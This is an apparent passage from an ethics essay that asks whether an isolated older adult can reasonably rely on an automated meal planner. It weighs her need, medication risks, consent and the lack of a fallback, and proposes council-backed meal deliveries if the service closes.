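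The hardest case is the older adult who has no daughter or neighbour to help and can't afford a carer. She easily meets the first condition, because without the planner she eats badly or has to move into residential care. Whether she meets the second depends on her medication. If a pharmacist can give the planner a list of safe recipes, the worst likely result of a fault may be a few days of poor meals. But if her medication could make a common food deadly and nobody can check the menus, residential care may be the better choice, even though she would have less say over her day.

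The fourth condition is difficult because her ability to weigh such information is declining. The best time to ask her is early, while she can still say what she would accept and when she would want someone else to take over. Later, whoever decides for her should follow what London and Heidari call the substituted judgment standard and choose what she would have chosen by her own goals and values, even though her relatives might prefer the safest option.

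She fails the third condition, because a cupboard of tinned food would see her through an outage but not a permanent closure. She can still reasonably rely on the planner. Requiring a lasting fallback would deny the planner to the people who gain most from it, so the condition is better suited to people who have a fallback to keep.

But that doesn't make her situation acceptable. A honey collector may also be right to go into a forest where there are tigers, because his family would otherwise go hungry, but he is still badly off for having to make that choice. The older adult can't create her own fallback, but her council, for example, could agree in advance to deliver meals if the planner closes. This would probably cost far less than sending a carer every day.
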